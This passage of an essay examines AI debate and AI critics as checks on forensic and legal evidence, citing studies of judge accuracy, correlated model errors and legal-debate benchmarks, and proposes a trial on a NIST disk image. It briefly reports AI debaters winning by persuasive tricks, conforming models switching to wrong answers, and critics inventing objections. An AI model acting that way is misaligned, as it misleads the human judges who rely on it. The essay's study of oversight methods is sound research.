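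Intelligence agencies use red teams, which attack assessments to test them. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet military strength and aims. The critics accused the agency of complacency, but several of their estimates of Soviet weapons later proved far too high. People whose job is to disagree can mislead whoever has to decide, like the critic that won by writing at length.

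Carro and colleagues' experiment supports keeping reviewers apart. The majority vote of several human judges who had read the same debate separately was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43.1 percent before the debate. Discussion did not improve the judges' accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree cut their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In groups of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the others' answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did.

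An AI critic usually sees the answer it is criticizing, as the second FBI examiner did. The employee could instead have her system examine the disk image first and record its estimate of when someone copied the price list. The system would then read the company's report and start arguing.

All of the debaters in these experiments argued over a fixed story or problem. A human expert for the opposing side can also visit the office, interview the IT staff, ask for a backup that nobody has mentioned, and testify under cross-examination, none of which the AI systems could do. But an expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Many defendants will get no expert at all, and in their cases it is more useful to compare an AI critic with having no critic.

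### Using debate on contested evidence

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both debaters had read the whole story, but in an investigation both sides rarely have all the evidence. The company has the disk image and the tool log, while the employee may have only a dismissal letter. A system working from the letter could point out that the report doesn't mention a time zone, but it couldn't show that 02:14 was in UTC. In Phillip Mendoza's case, neither side could have given a debater the connection records, because Cybercheck had not kept them.

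A court or an agreement between the parties could solve the problem of unequal access by giving both systems the same hashed image. The critic could then look for evidence the first agent missed, which checking citations can't do, as long as that evidence still exists. If a backup log clears the employee, the critic has a strong incentive to find and quote it. A program would compare the quotation with the image, much as it would check a forensic agent's citations.

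Two systems may also share a mistake. The agent that read 02:14 UTC as New York time may face an opponent that reads it the same way. If A and B each miss a certain kind of error one time in five, and do so independently, both miss it one time in 25. If they are copies of one model and miss the error in the same cases, both miss it one time in five.

In two studies, combining different models did little to reduce errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one automated judge had been confidently wrong. A panel of three language models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them, although the answer key may be wrong in some of these cases. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top models made mostly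 the same mistakes.

A panel only votes, while debate rewards each system for finding what is wrong with the other's answer. Carro and colleagues also found that discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five different models. But an incentive to find an error doesn't help a system that can't recognize it. A parser that shows its time zone would be more likely to expose this mistake than a third language model.

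Liu and colleagues' results make persuasion the most serious objection to debate. A detective story is fairly close to a criminal case, and their human judges did little better than chance. However, the judges had no program marking verified quotations in the speeches, and the researchers had asked the debaters to choose tricks over clarity. In a real dispute, the person running the debate could set a short word limit, swap the order of the speeches for half of the judges, and require each side to name the record that would settle the matter. The judge should then open that record. If the disagreement comes down to one row of a parser's output, she can check that row instead of deciding which system sounded more convincing.

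Nobody has shown that these precautions are enough in a contested case. Until someone does, a critic's output is best treated as a list of points to check. If B reports that the 02:14 timestamp is in UTC, the employee's expert can confirm it from the parser's documentation in minutes. Even if B also invented three other objections, she loses only the time it takes to dismiss them.

### Trials on legal, forensic and audit work

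A few researchers have tried debate on legal tasks. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tested models on questions about contracts. A single model answered 83.4 percent correctly, while groups of three to seven models that discussed the questions got between 79.8 and 80.6 percent, depending on how they reached a decision, and generated up to six times as much text. In most versions the group chose the answer itself, which is not exactly the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, but a version that used a model as judge scored no better.

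*L-MAD* (2026) structures the debate more like a trial. One model argues that a conclusion follows from a premise under the Japanese Civil Code, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides as the presiding judge. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) simulates a juvenile court in seven turns and logs every public statement, each side's private strategy and each change in the judge's opinion. A second party could replay that log step by step. Both projects give the models the facts, as a stated premise or a table of data, so neither tests whether a debater can find evidence on a seized disk.

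No one seems to have published a trial of debate on forensic examinations or audit files. The closest thing is Protocol SIFT++, in which a component that tries to disprove findings led the agent to withdraw its claim about a rootkit. However, this was one investigation rather than a measured comparison.

A proper trial wouldn't be hard to arrange, because NIST's practice case already has a disk image and a key of 20 facts. Researchers could write reports on the case that contain known mistakes, such as a wrong time zone or an overlooked backup log, and ask human examiners to approve or reject each finding, with and without an AI critic. They would need to count the mistakes the critic helped examiners catch and the correct findings it led them to reject. They should also run the trial on a private image, because NIST's answers are public.
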